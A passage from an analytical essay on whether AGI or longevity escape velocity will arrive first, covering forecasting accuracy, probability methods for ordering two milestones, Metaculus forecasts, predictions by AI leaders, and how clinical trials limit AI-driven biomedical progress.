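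The XPT provides little support for a general rule. Its four AI results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Its two climate results both depended on subsidies and on demand for expensive clean products. If each field's errors were equally likely to be in either direction, the two fields would err in opposite directions half the time by chance.

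The cases are explained somewhat better by how quickly developers can learn from each version and how well scientists understand the biology. Developers can build a new AI model or solar panel, test it and improve the next one within months, and extra money lets them do this faster. Carbon-capture plants are large and slow to build, so their developers get fewer chances to learn. Scientists understood the biology relevant to a COVID-19 vaccine better than that relevant to an HIV vaccine, because most people recover from COVID-19 and almost nobody recovers from HIV without treatment. On this account, LEV looks more like the HIV vaccine, since nobody has recovered from ageing. But an explanation is easy to fit to a few cases when the results are already known, so this one needs testing on new forecasts.

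### The limits of the record

Muehlhauser looked for a study that could settle how accurate long-range forecasts have been, but did not find one. He paid for a new study by the researchers behind the Tauri Group's work, and its results were also hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few state how confident the forecaster was. Forecasters also often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers.

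The lack of a baseline makes success rates especially hard to interpret. If 80% of a list came true, the forecasters may have been skilful or may have listed things that everyone expected. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight forecasting methods in the Tauri Group's study beat a random guess, but it isn't obvious what counts as a random guess about an invention's date, and Muehlhauser did not find the study's version convincing.

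The choice of questions also affects the results. People who design AI benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail but that seem within reach, and AI companies then work to raise their scores. Forecasts about benchmarks therefore concern the tasks on which AI is most likely to improve quickly, and may understate how long other abilities will take. In medicine, the AIDS vaccine is famous for being so late and the COVID-19 vaccine for being developed so fast. Forecasts about ordinary drugs attract less attention when the drugs arrive roughly on time.

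The studies support the sceptics on exact years, but not on everything more than ten years away. A forecaster can know that something is likely within a few decades without knowing in which decade it will happen. Under the rule Fye and colleagues used, a 2026 prediction that AGI will arrive in 2050 would count as correct if it arrived between about 2043 and 2057. The long-range forecasts they studied met that standard only one time in seven. However, in 1967 Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted most of the computing technology of 2000, and the mental-health panel's 30-year forecasts were better than chance.

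Better evidence will come slowly, as the next large group of XPT questions is not due to be answered until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The 2030 results will be the tournament's first test of forecasts made about eight years ahead.

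## Computing which milestone comes first

A forecaster can be badly wrong about dates and still be right about which of two milestones comes first, and RAND's panels may turn out to be an example. To calculate the probability that one milestone comes before the other, a forecaster needs the full probability distribution for each arrival date and a view of how the two milestones affect each other.

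### From two distributions to one probability

Milestone A comes before milestone B if A happens in a year when B has not happened yet. Suppose that the two are independent, meaning that the date of one tells us nothing about the date of the other. For each year, the forecaster multiplies the chance that A happens then by B's survival function, and adds up the results:

P(A before B) = Σ P(A happens in year t) × P(B has not happened by the end of year t).

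The sum leaves out ties, where both milestones arrive in the same year. Engineers use the same method to find how often a part's strength will exceed the stress on it. *Shiha Distribution* (2026), a paper on reliability statistics, gives the calculation as an integral over continuous time, which removes the ties.

The milestone with the earlier median is not always more likely to come first. Suppose A will happen in either year 10 (51%) or year 100 (49%), and B in either year 5 (49%) or year 50 (51%). A's median is year 10 and B's is year 50, but if the two are independent, B has about a 74% chance of coming first. The table gives the probability of each of the four combinations.

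| | B in year 5 (49%) | B in year 50 (51%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A in year 10 (51%)** | 25%, B first | 26%, A first |
| **A in year 100 (49%)** | 24%, B first | 25%, B first |

A comes first only 26% of the time. Its median is year 10 because it has a 51% chance of arriving then, but B has a 49% chance of having arrived already. If A instead had a 49% chance of arriving in year 10 and a 51% chance of arriving in year 100, its median would jump to year 100, but its chance of coming first would fall only from 26% to 25%.

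### Two constant hazards

The arithmetic is simplest when each milestone has a constant hazard rate. Suppose the rate is 5% a year for AI and 2% a year for LEV. In the first year, there is a 4.9% chance that only AI arrives (0.05 × 0.98), a 1.9% chance that only LEV does (0.95 × 0.02), and a 0.1% chance of both. If neither arrives, the next year has the same odds. AI therefore has a 71% chance (4.9 / 6.9) of coming first.

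In continuous time, the probability that AI comes first is AI's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or 5/7 (71.4%). *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) gives this rule as a special case of its formula. The median waits are 14 years for AI and 35 for LEV, but LEV still has a 29% chance of coming first.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

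| Change | Calculation | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/(5 + 2) | 71% |
| LEV has a 20% chance of being impossible | 0.2 + 0.8 × 5/7 | 77% |
| A slowdown halves AI's rate only | 2.5/(2.5 + 2) | 56% |
| A slowdown halves both rates | 2.5/(2.5 + 1) | 71% |
| Present AI tools double biology's rate | 5/(5 + 4) | 56% |
| Biology's rate rises fivefold once the AI milestone arrives | 5/(5 + 2) | 71% |

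The second row assumes that AI is certain to arrive. If AI also had a 20% chance of being impossible, independently of LEV, AI would come first 62% of the time, LEV would come first 34% of the time, and neither would happen 4% of the time. The chance that AI comes first would be 64% if we counted only the cases where at least one milestone happens, so forecasters need to say whether their figure includes the cases where neither does.

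Halving AI's rate and doubling biology's have the same effect on which milestone is likely to come first, because that depends only on the ratio of the rates. But the first milestone takes 22 years to arrive on average if AI slows down, and 11 if biology speeds up.

In the last row, AI affects biology only after the AI milestone has already come first, so this effect can't change the order. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) uses a method from the study of machine failures in which an engineer records when the first part fails and which part it was, and ignores everything later. Likewise, which milestone comes first depends only on the rates up to the first arrival.

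The jump still shortens the expected wait for LEV considerably. Once AI arrives, the average remaining wait falls from 50 years to 10. Across all cases, the median wait for LEV falls from 35 years to 17.

A forecaster who starts from published dates can therefore underestimate the chance that AI comes first. Suppose the forecaster knows LEV's full distribution, with its median 17 years away, but doesn't know that many of the early dates depend on AI arriving first. Putting that distribution into the formula for independent milestones gives AI a 56% chance of coming first, when the true figure is 71%. The formula treats every early LEV date as a chance for LEV to come before AI, although many of those dates are possible only because AI has already arrived.

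### Causes that affect both

Some causes affect both fields before either milestone arrives. An economic boom can increase funding for both, and a war can close laboratories and cut off chip supplies. Other causes affect the two fields differently. Investors may move money from biotechnology to AI, or a government may restrict AI research but not medical research. If biologists rely heavily on AI tools, the same restriction would slow both fields.

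Suppose each field is equally likely to progress at double or half its usual rate. The forecast for each field alone is the same however the two speeds are linked, but the forecast of which milestone comes first depends on that link.

| Link between the fields | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|
| Both fast or both slow | 71% |
| No link | 68% |
| One fast and the other slow | 65% |

When both fields are fast or both are slow, the ratio of their rates stays at 5 to 2. When one is fast and the other slow, AI has a 91% chance of coming first if it is the fast one and 38% if it is the slow one, for an average of 65%. These differences are small, but a cause that slows one field much more than the other has a larger effect. A war that cut both rates to 1% a year would leave AI with a 50% chance of coming first. If the war has a 30% chance of happening, AI's overall chance falls to 0.7 ×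 71% + 0.3 × 50%, or 65%.

In each case, the forecaster calculates how likely each order is for each state of the shared cause, treating the fields as independent given that state, and then averages the results. *Copula representations and order statistics for conditionally independent random variables* (2011) does this for a cause that can take any value between 0 and 1.

A forecaster who suspects a link between two milestones but can't name its cause can model the link with a copula, a function that ties two distributions together without changing either one. *Use of copula functions in error assessment due to deviation from dependence* (2025) uses copulas to measure the error in an engineer's estimate when the parts of a machine tend to fail together but the engineer assumes they don't. A named cause is better where there is one, because more people can usefully debate the likelihood of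 a war, for example, than the shape of a copula.

When several causes act at once, it is easier to simulate the future many times. In each run, a computer first draws the shared conditions, such as whether there is a war and how much money each field receives. It then draws a date for each milestone at the rates that fit those conditions. If AI comes first, the computer redraws the remaining wait for LEV at the new rate. It then records the order of the milestones and the gap between them. After 10,000 runs, the random error in a figure near 71% is about one percentage point, much smaller than the uncertainty about the rates.

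*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous forum post, describes a simulation of this kind. Each run draws a date for AGI from a curve fitted to a Metaculus forecast with a median of 2034, then determines at random whether humanity survives. If it does, the simulation assumes an 80% chance that people eventually solve ageing, after an average wait of five years. For an American born in 2001, the simulation gives a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved, a 35% chance of dying because of AGI and a 10% chance of dying before AGI. In the remaining 12% of cases, the person survives AGI but dies of something else, nearly always because nobody ever solves ageing.

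The simulation can't show which milestone comes first, because it assumes nobody solves ageing before AGI. The way it models the wait between AGI and a solution to ageing is also doubtful. A constant hazard with an average wait of five years gives an 18% chance of success in the first year after AGI, more than in any later year. A commenter objected that experiments on ageing take time because people have to age. Adding a minimum wait before the hazard begins, such as the length of a clinical trial, would partly answer this objection.

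### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus has questions on which milestone will come first, when each will arrive, and what happens after AGI. Its question *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity* is about AI that is better than people at virtually everything, and applies only if at least one of the two milestones happens by 2300. The table shows how the forecasts have changed.

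| Date | Superintelligence before LEV | LEV, median date | Radical life extension widely available five years after AGI | First general AI system, median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 89% | February 2058 | 46% | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | May 2060 | 35% | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | 92% | September 2050 | 60% | – |
| October 2025 | 92% | May 2054 | 65% | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | – | – | 53% | February 2033 |
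| October 2026 | – | – | – | November 2030 |

The forecast of which milestone comes first hardly moved, but the forecasts of when each would arrive moved a lot. Metaculus' median date for LEV moved by more than three and a half years between September and October 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 140 to 142. Two new forecasters can't easily have caused that alone, so some of the existing ones probably changed their predictions.

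In January 2025, Metaculus showed a 35% chance of life extension after AGI, based on 49 forecasters. In October, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) had 88 forecasters. Almost half of them were new, so we can't tell from the totals whether the earlier forecasters changed their minds or the new ones moved the forecast. By June 2026, with 98 forecasters, the figure on the page for Metaculus' *25 year lifespan increase discovery by 2067* had fallen back to 53%.

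A larger crowd's forecast is not necessarily steadier. About 1,500 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) by February 2025, when the median forecast was April 2030. In October 2025 the median was June 2033, according to the page for a related question by the user Anthony (2020), and by October 2026 it was back in 2030. Some of this movement must be a reaction to news about AI, which a good forecast should reflect. But a reader who uses any one of these dates should expect it to change by several years within a year.

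### Calculating the order from the dates

In late October 2026, Metaculus gave the first general AI system a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. For LEV, the table uses the December 2024 distribution, whose quartiles are 2039, 2060 and 2189. The table treats the two milestones as independent. It spreads LEV's probability evenly between consecutive quartiles, and spreads the first quarter evenly from now to 2039.

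| When general AI arrives | Chance | Chance that LEV has not happened yet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2028 | 25% | 99% | 24.8% |
| March 2028 to November 2030 | 25% | 95% | 23.8% |
| November 2030 to October 2036 | 25% | 87% | 21.8% |
| After October 2036, or never | 25% | 64% | 16.0% |
| **Total** | | | **86%** |

The 64% is the least certain number because it depends on how late AI might be. It comes from a curve with a long right tail, fitted to the three AI quartiles. The total would be 90% if late AI always came just after October 2036, and 70% if it always came after LEV.

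Superintelligence should come later than general AI. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the user casens asked how long superintelligence will take to arrive after "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier set of tests than general AI. The median answer fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 28 in October 2026. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system.

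Medians can't simply be added when the distributions are lopsided. Forecasters gave the wait a 25% chance of being shorter than nine months and a 25% chance of being longer than 117. Adding random draws from curves fitted to both forecasts gives a median of about 2032 for superintelligence. Its chance of coming before LEV is then about 82%, compared with the 92% that forecasters gave directly in October 2025.

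### Whether the answers agree

The forecasts could still be consistent despite the gap, because the 82% figure assumes that the two milestones are independent. However the milestones are related, the probability that general AI comes first is at least about 55%, because AI has a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036 and LEV has about a 20% chance. The probability could be as high as 100% if late AI always went with late LEV, since AI's date is earlier than LEV's at all three quartiles.

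The separate date forecasts are compatible with any probability from 55% to about 100% that AGI comes first, and 92% makes sense if most early LEV dates depend on AI. The forecasts for life extension after AGI suggest that many forecasters see such a link. The choice of average matters too. In October 2024, the median on the order question was 89% but the mean was only 80%, evidently because a minority thought LEV had a good chance of coming first. Self-selection among forecasters could also have shifted all of these figures.

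Other forecasts are harder to reconcile. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by June 2041. They also gave a 53% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within five years of AGI. If that chance is the same whenever AGI arrives, there is at least a 40% chance (75% × 53%) of widely available radical life extension by June 2046. Yet forecasters gave only a 53% chance that medicine will add 25 years to the average lifespan by January 2067.

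These numbers leave 13 percentage points for the two decades after 2046. The hazard rate would have to be about 14% a year in the first five years after AGI and then drop to about 1%. That could happen if five years of failure showed that the problem was extremely hard. More likely, different people answered the two questions, or the forecasters expected a 25-year gain to take decades to prove.

The forecast for longevity escape velocity (LEV) also seems inconsistent with the forecast for its follow-up question. In December 2024, forecasters gave LEV about an 83% chance of happening by the end of 2499, but only a 43% chance of following the development of effective life-extending therapies. Since LEV could hardly happen without such therapies, the second figure should be at least as high as the first, unless the follow-up question allows only a limited time for LEV to follow.

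The LEV forecast is roughly consistent with one forecast of life expectancy. In the same month, Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) had a median of May 2060 for a life expectancy of 100, which was also the median for LEV. If the yearly gain grew steadily from 0.2 years now to one year in 2060, a country that starts at 85 would reach 100 around 2053. That date would be later, and closer to 2060, if the gain grew more slowly at first and faster towards the end.

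### What each question counts

The definitions may explain some of these differences. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria from Metaculus. These criteria require a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try to expose it as a machine. The system has to pass its tests, but nobody has to be using it.

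Longevity escape velocity (LEV) has two definitions on the same site. The question about when it will arrive uses a country's life expectancy. An early version of the question about which milestone comes first instead counted a therapy if more than half of the 70-year-olds who took it within five years of its development were still alive 50 years later. That version dated the therapy to the day doctors first gave it to a person.

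The first patient would receive such a therapy long before it could affect a country's death rates. The next table shows how the answer for general AI changes with LEV's date.

| LEV's date | Chance that general AI comes first |
|---|---|
| As forecast in December 2024 | 86% |
| Six years earlier, to match the median of October 2025 | 81% |
| Ten years earlier, to count from the first patient | 74% |

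Matching the stages also exposes a weakness in the LEV forecast, which gives LEV a 25% chance of arriving before June 2039. Successful drugs take an average of 10.5 years to get from their first trial to approval. At that pace, the treatment would have to enter trials by the end of 2028, and there would still be no time for it to reach most older people before June 2039. Either forecasters expect medicine to move much faster than it has so far, or many of them gave an early date without working back through the stages. If the second explanation is right, LEV's early dates deserve less weight and AI's chance of coming first should be higher than 86%.

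### A procedure for comparing two milestones

1. Choose the same stage for both milestones, such as the first working version or wide use, and write a resolution criterion for each.
2. Give each milestone a probability for several dates, and include the chance that it never happens.
3. List the causes that could move both dates. Estimate the second milestone's rate before the first has arrived separately from its rate afterwards, because only the earlier rate affects the order.
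4. Use the sum if the milestones are independent, and a simulation if they are not. Report the chance of each order, the chance that neither happens, and the likely gap.
5. Change one input at a time, and report the range of answers. If a plausible change reverses the order, say which one.

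## Whether AI progress sets the pace of biomedical progress

People who expect longevity escape velocity (LEV) soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that AI will greatly speed up medical progress. They think medicine is short of good ideas, which AI could supply in large numbers. Their critics think medicine is mainly short of evidence from patients, which takes years to collect however many ideas there are. Hardly anyone disputes that AI can help find drugs faster, but the two sides disagree about how much sooner that would bring treatments that work.

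### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known version of the fast view comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that "powerful AI" will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. By this term he means systems that not only analyse data but also plan and direct experiments as a senior scientist does. He accepts that more intelligence helps only where intelligence is in short supply, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots.

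Amodei thinks a shortage of intelligence limits progress in biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and account for more than half of the field's progress. He gives three reasons why AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. Many also began as small projects that few people thought promising. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue hundreds at once. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

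His evidence comes from projects that succeeded. It doesn't show how many equally clever and unfashionable ones failed, so it probably overstates what more intelligence would achieve.

Amodei's forecast includes a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150, which might then lead to longevity escape velocity. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, but another rise of 35 years would bring it only to 110. He acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood. If each halving of adult death rates adds about eight years, raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would require cutting those rates more than 400-fold.

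A weaker version of his argument would be enough for LEV. Record life expectancy used to rise by about three months a year. If AI made the whole process behind that rise four times as fast, life expectancy would rise by a year every year. That process includes testing treatments and getting them to patients, so speeding up discovery alone would not be enough.

Amodei has repeated the forecast several times. On an optimistic view of AI, the essay's timetable put the results in 2031 to 2036. In January 2025 he told an audience in Davos that doubling the lifespan in five to ten years was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he again gave five to ten years for most diseases, which is still 2031 to 2036, so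 his dates have hardly slipped.

The claim has become bolder. In the essay, the five to ten years began only once powerful AI existed, and Amodei expected some rare cancers to persist. In November 2026, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said, without either qualification, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called such a timetable for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness impossible.

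Amodei has also been more cautious at times. In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In August he wrote that marketing campaigns promising to cure cancer would not win public trust, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

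### Hassabis and Kurzweil

Demis Hassabis is chief scientist of Alphabet and chair of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. He founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, quotes him as saying that the end of disease is "within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so". Fortune (2026) reports that he believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. *Cure all disease* (2026) reports that he announced in August 2026 that he would spend more time on Isomorphic.

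Hassabis also accepts part of the slow view. In an interview that Hvylya reports, he expected to have a complete system for designing drugs in five to ten years and called clinical trials the harder problem. Trials and review now take about ten years. Unless they become much shorter, the first drugs from that system would arrive in 15 to 20 years, which doesn't fit with ending disease in "the next decade or so".

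Ray Kurzweil expects computers to solve the problem of trials too. In a 2025 lecture, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he predicted that "digital trials" on simulated patients would replace human ones. He also predicted that longevity escape velocity would arrive by roughly 2032, starting with the people who look after their health most carefully. In his 2024 book, which Switzer quotes, he says simulators can produce data on safety and effectiveness "in hours rather than the years" that trials take. Gander, in *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise*, says he expects trials on whole simulated populations by 2030.

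Doctors would have to compare such a simulator's predictions with what happens to real patients before they could trust it. They could do this with past trials of heart drugs, because some of those drugs worked and some did not. No drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so doctors have no successful case to test a simulator of ageing against. Even if Kurzweil's simulator existed by 2030, a human trial would have to confirm its first important prediction about ageing, and two years is little time for one.

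Kurzweil's starting point also looks too high. According to Business Today, he estimates that scientific progress already adds about five months to life expectancy each year, so the annual gain would need to grow 2.4-fold to reach twelve months by 2032. Steele puts the current gain at a couple of months, which would require a sixfold increase.

### How long each step takes

A drug company first chooses a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and designs a molecule that acts on it. It then tests the molecule in animals, runs three phases of human trials and applies for approval. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues, estimates the usual time for designing the molecule and for animal tests. The table's figures for the later stages come from BIO's study of drugs that won approval.

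| Step | Usual time | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Months to decades | AI can search genetic data and published research for new targets |
| Design the molecule | 4.5 years | Some companies now take 12 to 18 months |
| Test it in animals | 1 year | Little so far |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Some help with choosing hospitals and finding patients |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Same |
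| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Same |
| Review | 1.3 years | Companies write their reports faster |
| **Total, once a target is chosen** | **16 years** | |

If finding a target and designing the molecule took no time, developing a drug would take 11.5 years instead of 16. A drug started in January 2027 would reach patients in mid-2038. Development would be 1.4 times as fast, far short of the fourfold speed-up that would turn the old trend in life expectancy into LEV.

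Estimates of the later steps vary. An OpenAI paper gives an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials, compared with BIO's 9.2 for the three phases. With OpenAI's figure, the total would be 9.8 years if discovery were instant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives shorter times for the trials themselves: several months for phase 1, up to two years for phase 2 and one to four years for phase 3. BIO's figures are longer partly because they include the time companies spend between phases analysing results, raising money and planning the next trial. Companies could shorten those gaps without any change in biology or the law.

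Progress can be much faster after a long delay. Suppose that from 2030 AI allows companies to start trials of ten times as many drugs, each as good as today's. Patients would see no change until about 2040, but ten times as many new drugs would then arrive each year, provided there were enough patients and money for all the trials. Amodei could therefore be right about the pace of discovery but expect the cures about a decade too early.

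This delay would come after AGI, so it affects the date of LEV but not the order. It also makes Metaculus forecasters look optimistic for giving a 53% chance, in June 2026, that radical life extension would be widely available within five years of AGI. That would require the treatments to be in human trials already when AGI arrived, or the trials to be much shorter than they are now.

### Whether better drugs would mean faster trials

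Amodei expects trials to become shorter. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to distinguish its benefit from chance and weigh that benefit against side effects. Regulators approve a drug sooner when its benefit is large. He suggests that development could take about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once and a few rounds of improvement.

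Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, gives the most detailed reply in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it. Hospitals still have to recruit patients, the drug has to act in their bodies, and side effects take time to appear.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is her main example. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat whose ovaries they remove to cause bone loss. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. A company must show that its drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable, so a phase 3 trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Better drugs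 would not solve this problem, because the drugs already tend to work.

Some arithmetic shows when each of them is right. Suppose researchers divide a group of 70-year-olds equally between a treatment and a placebo, and count deaths. Let r be the death rate among the treated people divided by the rate among the others. For a 90% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of evidence, the trial must continue until about

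42 / (ln r)²

people have died. The table assumes that 2% of untreated people die in the first year and that their risk doubles every eight years.

| Effect of the treatment on death rates | Deaths needed | People needed for a one-year trial | People needed for a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 3,800 | 190,000 | 60,000 |
| 25% lower | 510 | 28,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% lower | 90 | 5,600 | 1,800 |
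| 82% lower | 14 | 1,200 | 400 |

The last row is de Grey's first therapy, which would make patients biologically 20 years younger. If it worked as he describes, a company could show within a year that it saves lives, with fewer participants than many ordinary trials recruit. The formula also explains why the COVID-19 vaccine trials were quick. Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, and the disease was spreading so fast that 170 cases appeared in the trial within a few months.

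A drug that slows ageing without repairing any damage would be much harder to test. If it halved the speed of ageing, then after three years patients would be biologically a year and a half younger than they would have been without it, and their death rate would be only 12% lower. A three-year trial would need about 140,000 people, but a ten-year trial would need only about 3,000 because the benefit would have more time to grow. The longer trial would therefore cost less.

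The first treatments will probably be weak, and researchers learn how to improve them by seeing how patients respond. A one-year trial can't show whether a benefit lasts or whether the treatment causes cancer ten years later. Regulators accept more risk when patients have no alternative. Steele describes how doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene therapy from scratch for a baby, KJ Muldoon. He received it in 2025, about six months after birth, and so far hasn't needed a liver transplant, which was his only other option. A healthy 60-year-old has much more to lose from an untested treatment.

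Amodei's proposal to test many drugs at once raises the chance that one of them works, but each generation still has to wait for the results of the last. Someone with 40 years left to live could benefit from three generations in a row if each takes 11.5 years, but those three would take only three years if each took one. LEV requires successive improvements, so its date depends more on how long each generation takes than on how many drugs are in trials.

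### Animals, markers and money

Researchers might avoid some long trials if animals predicted human results well. Amodei mentions drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%, but such results may not transfer to people. Eating less makes many laboratory mice live much longer, and two American teams began testing this in monkeys in the late 1980s. Julie Mattison and colleagues reported no gain in survival in *Impact of caloric restriction on health and survival in rhesus monkeys from the NIA study* (2012), while Ricki Colman and colleagues reported one in *Caloric restriction reduces age-related and all-cause mortality in rhesus monkeys* (2014). Differences in the monkeys' diets may explain the disagreement. The studies took more than 20 years to produce this unclear answer, even though the monkeys live less than half as long as people.

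Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a small improvement in how well an animal or laboratory model predicts human results can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. AI would therefore help more by improving these predictions than by producing millions of candidate molecules. Teslo argues that AI would need large amounts of human data to do this, mostly from small early trials.

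Researchers can also shorten trials by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the benefit patients care about. Regulators approve many blood-pressure drugs because they lower blood pressure, without waiting for trials to show that they prevent strokes. For ageing, the leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. Amodei thinks a reliable marker of ageing may be what the field needs most.

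The marker also has to stay reliable when companies design drugs to change it. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. Debra Echt and colleagues reported a trial of two of these drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the risk of death. Of the 755 patients who took one of them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A drug could similarly lower the age that an epigenetic clock estimates without making anyone live longer.

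Researchers normally check a surrogate by finding treatments that change it and seeing whether patients benefit. For ageing, they would first need a treatment that works and a long trial to prove it. Partial evidence could come from treatments for several age-related diseases, or from trials in dogs, whose lives are short enough for a trial to measure. Even with good data, approval can be slow. Teslo reports that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, largely because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay to combine it. If work on an ageing marker began in 2027 and took as long, the marker would be accepted in 2039.

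Long trials also discourage investment. Teslo cites a study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators approved most blood-cancer drugs on surrogate endpoints, but approved only about half of solid-tumour drugs that way. The same study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7–23%. AI companies may therefore use their best tools on cancer first and ageing later.

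Lack of money can hold up trials of cheap drugs too. Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed the TAME trial in the mid-2010s to test whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, delays age-related diseases. The trial needed about 3,000 people and six years, but ten years later they had not raised enough money to begin. No company can expect to profit much from metformin, because it is a generic drug.

Teslo thinks regulators could shorten the delay a great deal. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a separate review by the national regulator, and industry leaders told her that researchers there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. She wants the United States to adopt a similar system and put more effort into surrogate endpoints. Amodei also wants simpler rules. Such reforms would help drugs designed by people as well as those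 designed by AI, so if the lack of reform turns out to be what limits progress, legislators will set its pace more than AI does.

### What researchers on ageing expect

Fight Aging!'s *Perspectives on Aging Research and the Near Future of the Field* reprints predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, by 18 researchers in ageing and related subjects. Only four mention AI. Most of the 18 expect better measurements of ageing and more human trials, but give no date for a treatment that greatly lengthens life.

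The geneticist David Sinclair is the most optimistic, and predicts "whole-body rejuvenation" within ten years. Vera Gorbunova expects regulators to approve the first treatments against ageing. Matt Kaeberlein expects the FDA to approve a drug that slows ageing, but probably for pets first. Steven Austad, who bet that someone born before 2001 would live to 150, thinks real breakthroughs are more than five to ten years away. He expects most new products before then to be supplements, and doubts they will do more good than a healthy lifestyle. He therefore expects very long lives eventually, but does not expect AI to bring them soon.

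Felipe Sierra expects AI to dominate ageing research and researchers to find clinically useful biomarkers within five years. But he fears that both will draw money away from basic research on how ageing works, leaving AI with less and less new knowledge to use. AI could then slow biology down in the long run. This is only a worry so far, and a large rise in total funding could prevent the slowdown.

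Fight Aging! advocates developing treatments for aging as soon as possible, but estimates that ten years is fast for going from an idea to a first human trial, and that another decade may pass before ordinary patients can buy the drug. It therefore expects much of the delay to come after discovery.

### AI-designed drugs up to the end of 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In trials with nearly 3,000 patients, about 70% of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Takeda, its developer. Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026) reports that it also beat a rival drug from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct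 comparison. The FDA is expected to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Approval of zasocitinib would be weak evidence on whether AI shortens the whole path from discovery to approval. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulations along with machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. The rival drug already acted on the same protein, so AI did not have to find the target. The benefit shows within 16 weeks, but the FDA's decision will come more than three years after phase 3 began.

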